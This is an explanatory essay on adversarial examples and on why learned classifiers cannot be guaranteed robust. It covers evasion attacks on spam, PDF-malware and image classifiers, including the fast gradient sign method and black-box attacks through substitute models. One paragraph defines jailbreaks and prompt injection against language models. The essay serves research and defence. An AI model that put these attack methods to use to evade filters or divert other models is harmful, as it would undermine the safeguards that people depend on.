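# Why machine learning systems can be built and used before anyone can guarantee how they will behave

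## What a guarantee about a learned system would have to say

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Programs made this way read road signs, recognise faces, flag malicious files and answer questions in ordinary language, and many work well enough that people depend on them. A guarantee is a statement, backed by proof under stated assumptions, that a system behaves acceptably on every input in a defined set. Very few of these programs come with one, though security engineers normally want one. In their December 2016 blog post *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow describe a secure system as one that people can depend on, with a guarantee that it will behave as expected.

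Researchers began to see how wide the gap was in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues made accurate image classifiers mislabel photographs by changing them too slightly for people to notice. Inputs deliberately made to cause a model to err are called adversarial examples. A system can be accurate and still fail this way because building it requires only examples and a score, and a guarantee requires much more.

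### How a classifier is trained

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Krishna and Pratt (2024), in a lecture on computer vision, point out that a programmer can write down the steps for sorting a list of numbers but has no obvious way to hard-code the recognition of a cat. So engineers collect photographs of cats and other things, label them, and use a numerical procedure to find a rule that fits the labels.

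CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, is a simple example of the procedure. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers. In the simplest design, which the course Stanford CS231n (2025) uses as its starting point, the program multiplies those numbers by a table of weights, adds up the results to get a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. With 3,072 inputs and ten classes, the table has 30,720 weights. These adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them, and often has millions of parameters or more.

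Training means choosing the parameters. The engineer first defines a loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the correct labels and small when they agree, and averages it over the training examples:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $W$ is the set of all the parameters, $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its label. Gradient descent computes, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

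With the parameters held fixed, the same calculation gives the small change to the input photograph that changes the model's output fastest. Writers on attacks usually mean this direction by "the gradient", and an attacker can follow it as easily as an engineer follows the gradient with respect to the parameters.

### What a test score measures

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a system will do well on new ones. A program that only stored all 50,000 photographs with their labels would make no errors on them, but it would have to guess the label of any new one. Engineers therefore keep a test set out of training and count the system's errors on it.

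The quantity of interest is the population error, the probability that the classifier errs on a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can observe it directly, so the test error serves as an estimate. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* calculates how accurate that estimate is. With $n$ test examples, its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. About 10,000 examples are therefore enough to estimate the population error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A stricter bound that does not rely on large-sample approximations requires about 15,000. The estimate is more precise for an accurate classifier. If the true accuracy is 95%, the accuracy measured on 10,000 examples will usually be within about 0.4 points of it.

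This is real knowledge and easy to get, but it depends on two conditions. First, the engineer must not have used the test set to choose the model, a rule that researchers find hard to keep when they share one public test set for years. Second, the test examples must be independent draws from the same source as the training data, which statisticians call the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. If the source may change between training and use, we can conclude nothing about performance without a further assumption about how it changes, according to *Generalization*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook.

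Even ordinary use can depart from the assumption, since a new camera can be enough to lower a model's accuracy. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes photographing an apple in a mesh bag with his phone and giving the picture to a leading vision model, which tagged it only as "material". His family was not sure what it was either, though their best guess was an apple. An attacker can deliberately break both parts of the assumption. He can send unusual inputs, so the draws no longer come from the same source. He can also search for one input that causes a mistake and send it every time, so the draws are no longer independent. A model that errs on one input in a million has an excellent test score, but this attacker can make it err every time.

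### Average case and worst case, testing and verification

A guarantee is a claim that the output is acceptable for every input in some set, even in the worst case. A test score, however high, doesn't imply this because it is an average, and a few terrible outputs may barely change an average.

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, draw a matching distinction between testing and verification. Testing is running the system under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification is producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. Finding $n$ inputs that cause failure shows that at least $n$ such inputs exist. Security requires an upper bound on their number, and more testing can only raise the lower bound. Goodfellow and Papernot quote Edsger Dijkstra's earlier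 remark about software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

They also separate the choice between testing and proof from the choice of inputs. This distinction is useful because statistical learning theory can prove that a model's error is unlikely to exceed some threshold, but usually only for inputs from the same source as the training data. Its bounds are also very loose for modern networks. *Generalization in Classification* suggests that they might require trillions of training examples where thousands suffice in practice. A security guarantee requires proof, rather than testing, of how a model behaves on inputs that an opponent has picked.

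A guarantee also needs a precise statement of what to prove. Someone checking a sorting program has a written specification, which requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. A specification for a cat detector would have to define precisely which arrays of 3,072 numbers are pictures of cats, and nobody has such a definition. The slide deck *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy* argues that anyone who could state precisely what the model should do would not need machine learning to do it, and that the best we can hope for is to verify certain properties.

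Most researchers settled on a modest property, which requires the model's answer to stay correct for every image sufficiently close to a photograph with a known label. Goodfellow describes this as propagating labels from nearby examples, since the neighbours take the original's label and no person has to look at each of them. But the property covers only the neighbourhoods of photographs someone has already labelled. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs a system will meet, and that the neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. The true region of cat pictures around a cat picture is surely larger and less regular than a small box.

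### Counting the images around one photograph

Even a small box is large. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is a whole number from 0 to 255. Let each value move by up to 8 steps in either direction, a change that people can barely see. Each value then has 17 possible settings (fewer if it starts close to 0 or 255), and the number of images around one photograph is about

$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}.$$

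A computer that checked a billion images per second would need about $10^{3763}$ years to check every image in the box. Random sampling can't rule out failures either. If a million images drawn at random from the box all pass, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than about three in a million fail, but that could still mean something like $10^{3774}$ failures. An attacker can also use the gradient to search for failures instead of drawing images at random.

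A proof can cover every image in the box at once, so the number of images does not by itself make a guarantee impossible. For the simple weighted-sum classifier, the proof takes one line. Suppose that on the original photograph the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by a margin $m$. A change of at most $\varepsilon$ in each value can shrink that margin by no more than $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. If $m$ is larger than that product, "cat" stays ahead of "dog" on all $10^{3780}$ images, and eight more such comparisons cover the other classes. Deep networks have no such short formula for their exact worst case, and proofs about them are much harder.

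### The parts of a security claim

No one can prove or refute the claim that a model is robust until someone specifies what security engineers call a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do.

An attacker may want the system to make any mistake at all, or one particular mistake. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock, for example, must be taken for a person with access rather than for a random stranger. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and read outputs. Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently, even though it matters a great deal whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the winning class, and whether he can send trial inputs at all. It also matters who moves first. If the attacker must commit to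 his attacks before the defender acts, the defender can train on them and will usually win. If the defence is fixed and the attacker can adapt to it, as is realistic for a product on sale, defending the system is much harder.

The last part is the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change to an input that the attacker is allowed. Measuring that change requires a distance. The maximum-change distance, $L^\infty$, is the largest change to any single value, as in the counting example, where $\varepsilon$ was 8 steps out of 255. The Euclidean distance, $L^2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The two distances permit quite different attacks. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2 steps out of 255 each. At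 the budgets people use, a proof under one distance generally does not hold under the other.

Neither distance tracks meaning very closely. Goodfellow illustrates this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By Euclidean distance, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, while random noise that left a 4 recognizable as a 4 moved it by 4.8, so the harmless change counted as the larger one. Maximum change put them in the right order, at 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the nearest pair of different digits. This supports using maximum change for pictures of this sort, but the argument does not carry over to other fields. For malicious software, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) note in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, the natural constraint is that the altered file must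 still run and do its harm, whatever its distance from the original.

Goodfellow calls the contest over small, bounded changes a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security. A real attacker has no reason to keep changes within $\varepsilon$. Still, a defender who cannot protect a system against these small changes is in a poor position to promise broader protection.

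### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Once a budget is fixed, researchers report three figures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 unaltered test photographs right, so its clean accuracy is 95%. An attacker then alters each of those 9,500 within the budget and causes the classifier to get 4,300 of them wrong. It still gets 5,200 right, so its robust accuracy is 52%. Finally, a verifier proves, for 3,800 of the photographs, that no change within the budget can make the classifier wrong, so its certified accuracy is 38%.

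The model withstands every permitted change on somewhere between 38% and 52% of these photographs. Robust accuracy is the upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more of them. Certified accuracy is the lower bound, because a better method of proof might cover more, though this bound holds only with a stated confidence when the proof is statistical. The other 1,400 photographs are unresolved, since no attack on them has succeeded and no proof covers them. When a developer announces that a model is "52% robust", the figure comes from testing, which, as Dijkstra warned, can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none.

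Even the certified figure is partly an average. The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of 3,800 particular photographs. Using the figure to predict results on new photographs again requires assuming that all the photographs are drawn independently from one source. An operator can rerun the proof on each new image, but it can show only that the answer is stable. Checking that the answer is right requires a label, which the new image does not have.

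Some attacks on language models, which produce text in reply to text, fit this scheme badly. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that diverts it from the user's task to the attacker's. Neither has a natural $\varepsilon$, because the attacker can write anything. Experimenters mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result.

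### Three claims in one

The view that people can build and use machine learning systems before anyone can guarantee their behaviour conflates three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that capability grows faster than assurance. In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test," and called the verification of learned models a field in its infancy. Researchers can measure whether verification has caught up since then. They can score successive models on the same task over years to see whether robust and certified accuracy have risen as fast as clean accuracy. They can also track how large a network formal proofs can handle and how broad the proven properties are.

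Assurance might lag merely because few people work on it, so the lag doesn't show that attack is easier than defence. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, trace the difficulty of defence partly to the demand that a model produce good outputs for every possible input, when most models work well on only a small part of the inputs they could receive. They leave open whether defence is hopeless in principle or whether the defender might one day hold the advantage, as in cryptography. Controlled experiments can show what makes models vulnerable, and re-tests of published defences can show how often a stronger attacker succeeds, but neither can show that every future defence must fail. Showing that would require a theorem whose assumptions hold for the tasks people care about.

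The remaining claim, that organisations deploy the systems anyway, can be settled only by observing deployed systems and the people who run them. That claim was common early on. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, described rapid and widespread deployment alongside a growing recognition of new vulnerabilities, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, opened with much the same pairing. Deployment without a guarantee need not be careless. Goodfellow compared an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a defended one that did better under attack and worse on clean images. If all errors are equally bad, the defended model was the better choice only for an operator who expected at least about 7.1% of inputs to be adversarial. The defended model's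 accuracy under attack was an upper bound, so a stronger attack would raise that threshold.

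## The 2013 experiment that found adversarial examples

Spammers were fooling learned classifiers long before the term "adversarial examples" was in use. Early spam filters caught most junk mail until spammers noticed that adding a few innocent words got a message through. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described this as a game between a filter and a spammer and worked out the spammer's best move.

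Their filter, a common type called naive Bayes, scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is over a threshold. The spammer's best move is to make the easiest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". They tested this attack on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

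A filter designed for exactly this spammer missed only 93 spam messages. But the experiment assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other, and even then the contest did not stabilize over repeated rounds. When the spammer added words that the filter scored as innocent, the filter stopped scoring them that way in the next round. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter went back to scoring them as innocent.

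Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradient descent to attack classifiers, a method that works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one is likely to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum much like the one described earlier for CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew neither the detector's parameters nor its training data did almost as well. This attacker collected 100 files, noted how the detector labelled them, trained a substitute classifier on those labels and attacked the substitute.

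The neural networks in the same experiment looked much safer at first, because their scores were so flat far from the boundary between the two classes that the attack had almost no gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled the malicious file towards known legitimate ones. Many more files got past the networks, exploiting errors that the flat scores had made hard to find.

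Both studies attacked security filters, which people try to evade, and the altered input only had to keep serving the attacker's purpose. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) attacked networks that recognise objects in photographs, using altered photographs that looked the same as the originals. Goodfellow (2017) gives a timeline of the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*. He credits the 2004 work with fooling a spam filter, Biggio and colleagues with fooling neural networks, and the Szegedy paper with fooling ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly". The Szegedy paper was runner-up for the first test-of-time award of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*.

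### Searching for the smallest change

Write $x$ for the original image, as a list of $m$ pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives it. Pick a wrong label $l$, such as "ostrich" for a photograph of a bus. The attacker looks for a change $r$, which is another list of $m$ numbers to add to the pixels, that solves this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad\text{and}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

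The quantity $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change. The first condition requires the network to give the altered image the chosen wrong label. The second keeps every pixel of the altered image between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image.

Biggio and colleagues had limited how far the attacker could change an input and looked for the most convincing error within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the error and looked for the nearest image that produces it. Their experiment therefore measures how small a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ would have been enough for each image, rather than setting one in advance.

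No one can solve this problem directly by following a gradient, because the label $f(x+r)$ stays the same until it suddenly jumps to another. So they replaced the condition on the label with the loss from training, which does change smoothly:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$ is small when the network is confident that the altered image belongs to class $l$, and the attacker lowers it by adjusting the image. The positive number $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If $c$ is too large, the best solution leaves the image almost unchanged, and the label stays the same. If $c$ is too small, the solution changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of $c$ for the smallest change that still produced the label $l$.

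For each value of $c$ they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. Like gradient descent, it follows the gradient, but it also uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and choose better steps. The box constraint keeps each pixel within its range. The routine would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, so the search may have missed a closer adversarial example. Every distance in the paper is therefore an upper bound, and the networks may be more fragile than these distances indicate.

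The search needs the gradient at every step, so it is a white-box attack. By itself, it shows that the errors exist, but it is little evidence of whether someone without access to the model's internals could find them in another company's product.

### What the search found

Szegedy and colleagues tried the search on three kinds of network: several small classifiers for the handwritten digits of MNIST; AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012; and a network they called QuocNet, trained on about ten million images from YouTube. They added a car detector to QuocNet. In every network, they found an adversarial example very close to the original for every image they tried.

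They measured closeness by the root-mean-square change per value, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i^2}$, which they called the distortion. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two steps per value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The paper shows a random selection of these images, and AlexNet labelled every altered one "ostrich".

If the 64 photographs were chosen at random and the search succeeded on all of them, even this small sample lets us be 95% confident that the search would succeed on at least 95% of photographs from the same source. We can't tell from this sample how often a camera would produce such an image by accident, because the search looked for errors deliberately and didn't measure how often they occur.

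On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. The search kept altering each digit until the network got it wrong, so the small size of the distortion is more informative than the 0%. Random noise was much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of size 1, about 16 times as large, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

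The statistician Cosma Shalizi went through the paper with a reading group at Carnegie Mellon in November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he concluded from this comparison that the size of a change cannot be what fools the network, and that its structure must matter. (The slides give the noise as 0.1, but the paper's figure is 1, which makes his point stronger.) He also wondered whether other kinds of classifier would fail the same way and suggested that someone try a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had done that the year before, and one of their examples was a handwritten 3 that a linear support vector machine misclassified as a 7.

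### Examples that fool a second network

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each adversarial example exploits an accident of one network's training, in which case it should not fool a network trained separately. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. The first two learned from the same half but had hidden layers of different sizes. The third had the same design as the first but learned from the other half, so those two shared no training examples. They then made adversarial examples for the first network and tested them on the other two.

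| Change to the digits | Error of a network with a different design, same training data | Error of a network with the same design, different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, as found (distortion about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the same sizes | 2 to 3% | 2 to 3% |

In the form the search found them, the changes transferred rather weakly. About 94% of them failed to fool the network trained on the other digits, and its error was only about double what noise caused. This is partly because the search looks for the smallest change that fools the first network. Such a change usually ends just across that network's boundary, and there is no reason it should also cross another network's boundary.

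When the changes were enlarged to a distortion of 0.1 without altering their direction, the examples fooled the network with a different design almost every time and the network trained on different data nearly half the time. This is hard to explain if the errors are accidents of a particular network or training set. The networks must have learned something in common that makes changes in similar directions fool them.

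The enlarged changes are big enough, though, that they could turn one digit into another if made in the right direction. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a distortion of 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 2.8, almost exactly the distance Goodfellow found between the closest 4 and 9. The result is still convincing because noise of the same length did almost nothing.

Transfer also weakens the objection that a real attacker would not have the network's parameters. He could train his own network, craft adversarial examples against it, and send them to the network he cannot see, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with their 100 PDF files. But these measurements came from small networks on a simple task, so they did not establish how well examples would transfer between large image classifiers, let alone between commercial products.

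### An attempt at a guarantee

The paper also contains an early attempt to prove that a network has no adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues asked how much a network can magnify a change to its input. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores that the network computes for image $x$, a Lipschitz constant is a number $L$ such that

$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

for every image $x$ and every change $r$. A network with $L = 3$ can turn a change of length 1 in the image into a change of length 3 in the scores, but never more. Mathematicians usually reserve the name for the smallest number that works. Any larger number is also a valid bound, only a less useful one.

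Suppose that "bus" leads every other class by 10 points on some photograph. A change to the image has to wipe out that lead before the label can change. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|$, so the label is safe against every change shorter than $10/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. If $L$ were 1, this safe distance would be about 7. AlexNet takes about 150,000 values, so the average distortion of 0.0065 is a Euclidean length of about 2.5, and the proof would have ruled out a typical adversarial example from the experiment. (A network that responds so sluggishly might never build up a lead of 10 points, which is one reason why engineers can't simply force $L$ to be small.)

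To find an $L$ for a deep network, one can bound each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then, in AlexNet, replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step never moves two inputs further apart. The first can stretch a change by at most a certain factor, known as the largest singular value of the table, which a computer can calculate. Since the output of one layer is the input of the next, the factors multiply. Szegedy and colleagues give bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights all over the image, and its three fully connected ones:

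$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 790{,}000$$

This leaves out the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between some of the other layers. With $L = 790{,}000$, a lead of 10 points guarantees the label only against changes shorter than about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to a digital image is one step in one value, which is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers only the original photograph.

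A bound this large does not show that adversarial examples exist, either. Szegedy and colleagues note that small bounds would rule such examples out, but large ones do not necessarily mean that there are any. The search had already shown that they exist.

The product is so large partly because multiplying the bounds assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum amount. For example, a first layer might stretch horizontal changes tenfold and shrink vertical ones to a tenth, and a second layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave the length of every change unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

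Something like this happens in AlexNet. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the calculation for a trained copy of AlexNet without normalisation, counting only the convolutional layers, and gets a product of about 2,510. (The 2013 figures give about 16,000 for the same five layers, but several trained versions of AlexNet exist.) The paper then measures the most that the network stretches any tiny change to each of 500 ImageNet photographs. The largest value was 1.44, so the product was about 1,700 times too high for these photographs. According to the paper, this is because the change that one layer stretches most is usually not one that the previous layer can produce, and because the steps between layers tend to shrink distances.

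The same study compared a million random pairs of photographs. After passing through the network, the difference between two photographs was never more than 0.0073 times its original size. Relative to its size, the worst tiny change to a photograph therefore had about 200 times as much effect as swapping the photograph for a different one. Attackers exploit this imbalance. But 1.44 is the largest value in a sample of 500 images, so other images could have higher values.

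Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, write that, as far as they know, Szegedy and colleagues gave the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Approximations can still improve on the plain product. By examining neighbouring layers in pairs, Scaman and Virmaux lowered their bound for AlexNet from about 36 million to about 5.5 million, which is still too large to be useful as a guarantee.

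Shalizi had a more basic complaint. He called the Lipschitz argument "not very persuasive" as an explanation, because the constant describes a network's behaviour over all possible inputs, while an adversarial example depends only on its behaviour near one image. A network could be stable around every photograph and still have a very large Lipschitz constant because it was unstable on images of static. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, later derived bounds that hold only around a given input and are tighter than the global ones. They reported the largest distances from an input yet proven to contain no adversarial examples for networks as large as AlexNet.

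### Rare, and yet near every photograph

The experiment raised the question of how the networks could do well on test images they had never seen when, for every image the researchers tried, there was a nearly identical one that the networks misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, so that a test set almost never contains one, but also dense, so that there is one near virtually every test case. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which can be found as close as you like to any point on the number line, even though a point chosen at random has zero probability of being rational.

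The noise results fit the first half of this conjecture. Random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones caused very few errors, so only a small minority of directions must lead to an error. The only evidence for the second half is the images the researchers tried, and they said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

The comparison with fractions can't be exactly right. A network's scores change continuously, so if "ostrich" has the highest score on one altered image, it also has the highest score on every image close enough to that one. The errors must therefore fill small regions rather than single points, though these regions could still be far too small for random sampling to hit.

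Shalizi's reading group saw no contradiction to explain. One member pointed out that errors with negligible probability do not affect the average test error, however they are spread. Shalizi went further and suggested that "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do." The procedure trains the network to give the right answers on a finite collection of images. There are big gaps around every image, and nothing in the procedure makes the network behave sensibly inside them. He supported this by claiming that even ten million images are far fewer than the dimension of the input space, which is wrong, since AlexNet's inputs have only about 150,000 values. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because even ten million points are very sparse in 150,000 dimensions.

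Another member of the group, David Choi, asked whether the effect might arise in high dimensions generally, not only in neural networks. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so unless the classes are very far apart, most points will be close to some boundary between them. The next month, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed instead that the effect occurs because the networks behave too much like simple weighted sums.

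Szegedy and colleagues had also tried to fix the problem by continually making new adversarial examples during training and mixing them in with the ordinary digits. The resulting network made fewer errors on ordinary test digits. Shalizi was not convinced that this removed the adversarial examples, since the training might only have moved them somewhere else. To find out, someone would have had to attack the retrained network again, because the lower error rate was measured only on unaltered digits.

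## Experiments on why adversarial examples exist

Whether adversarial examples will disappear as models improve depends on what causes them. More data should remove them if the cause is too little data, but may not help if the cause is how people build and train networks. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted explanation, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still reported no consensus. But researchers have run experiments on three explanations: that networks are too much like weighted sums, that they rely on real patterns people don't see, and that they assign far too many images to each class.

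### Small changes that add up

Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values (an image 224 pixels square, in three colours), with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker may change each value by 0.007. If he raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the changes push the score the same way:

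$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$$

If he picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of their number:

$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03$$

The aligned change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. A larger image has a larger $n$, so an attacker can move the score further without changing any single value more. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did little damage.

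A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image the gradient supplies a weighted sum that approximates its loss. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the $i$-th pixel value, then for a small change $r$

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i r_i.$$

Each $r_i$ must lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The sum is therefore largest when $r_i$ is $\varepsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative:

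$$r = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search needed many. If networks curved sharply around each image, the approximation would break down well before the edge of the budget, and such a crude attack would usually fail. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it usually worked:

| Model and data | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
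|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST budget is a quarter of the full pixel range, which anyone would notice, though people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the method produces an error rate of about 63 to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the linear account, because a sixteen times larger budget should cause many more errors in a nearly linear network.

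Goodfellow and colleagues tested other consequences of their account by moving a handwritten 4 further and further along the sign direction. The class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the classifications stayed wrong over a wide range of $\varepsilon$.

They also tested Shalizi's doubt about retraining by attacking a network again after training it on adversarial examples generated throughout training, a method now called adversarial training. This reduced the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, which is expected if random changes hardly affect the scores. The 17.9% applies only to the attack used in training, so a stronger attack could produce a higher error rate.

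Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another because separately trained networks all resemble the same linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its inputs. They made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an image by its closeness to a learned template. When the deep network and the simpler model were both wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes.

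The argument is incomplete because real differences between classes add up in the same way as the attacker's changes. Suppose every value with a positive weight tended to be 0.1 higher in cat pictures than in dog pictures, and every value with a negative weight 0.1 lower. The two classes' scores would then be about 150 points apart, and a change of 10.5 points would be harmless. High dimension and linearity lead to adversarial examples only if the classifier relies on differences about as small as the attacker's budget.

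Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made a related objection and showed that some linear classifiers resist these attacks. They attributed the attacks' success to decision boundaries that tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. For example, if one corner pixel is black in nearly every training photograph, a classifier can give it an enormous weight with almost no effect on accuracy. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer by brightening that pixel slightly. Tanay and Griffin regarded this as overfitting, and the problem shrank to a minimum when they penalised large weights heavily. The classifier then came close to choosing the class with the nearest average image.

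*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity directly. Many networks are exactly weighted sums within each of a great number of small regions, and the paper's method computes where a straight line through image space crosses from one region to the next. Taken literally, the linear account implies that a photograph and its adversarial version lie in the same region. They lay in different ones, and the network was less linear along the direction given by the gradient's sign than along a random direction. A looser version of the account could still hold, because the slopes in neighbouring regions may differ only a little. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks which take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, do better than a single step, which should not happen if the first gradient contained all the information the attacker needed.

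The gradient at an image is enough to find many errors, but the linear account does not explain why training would give a network weights that are so easy to exploit.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks have such weights because they improve accuracy. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has done his worst within the budget:

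$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+r)\Big] > 0$$

They call a feature that meets only the first condition non-robust. Training that rewards accuracy alone makes no distinction between the two kinds.

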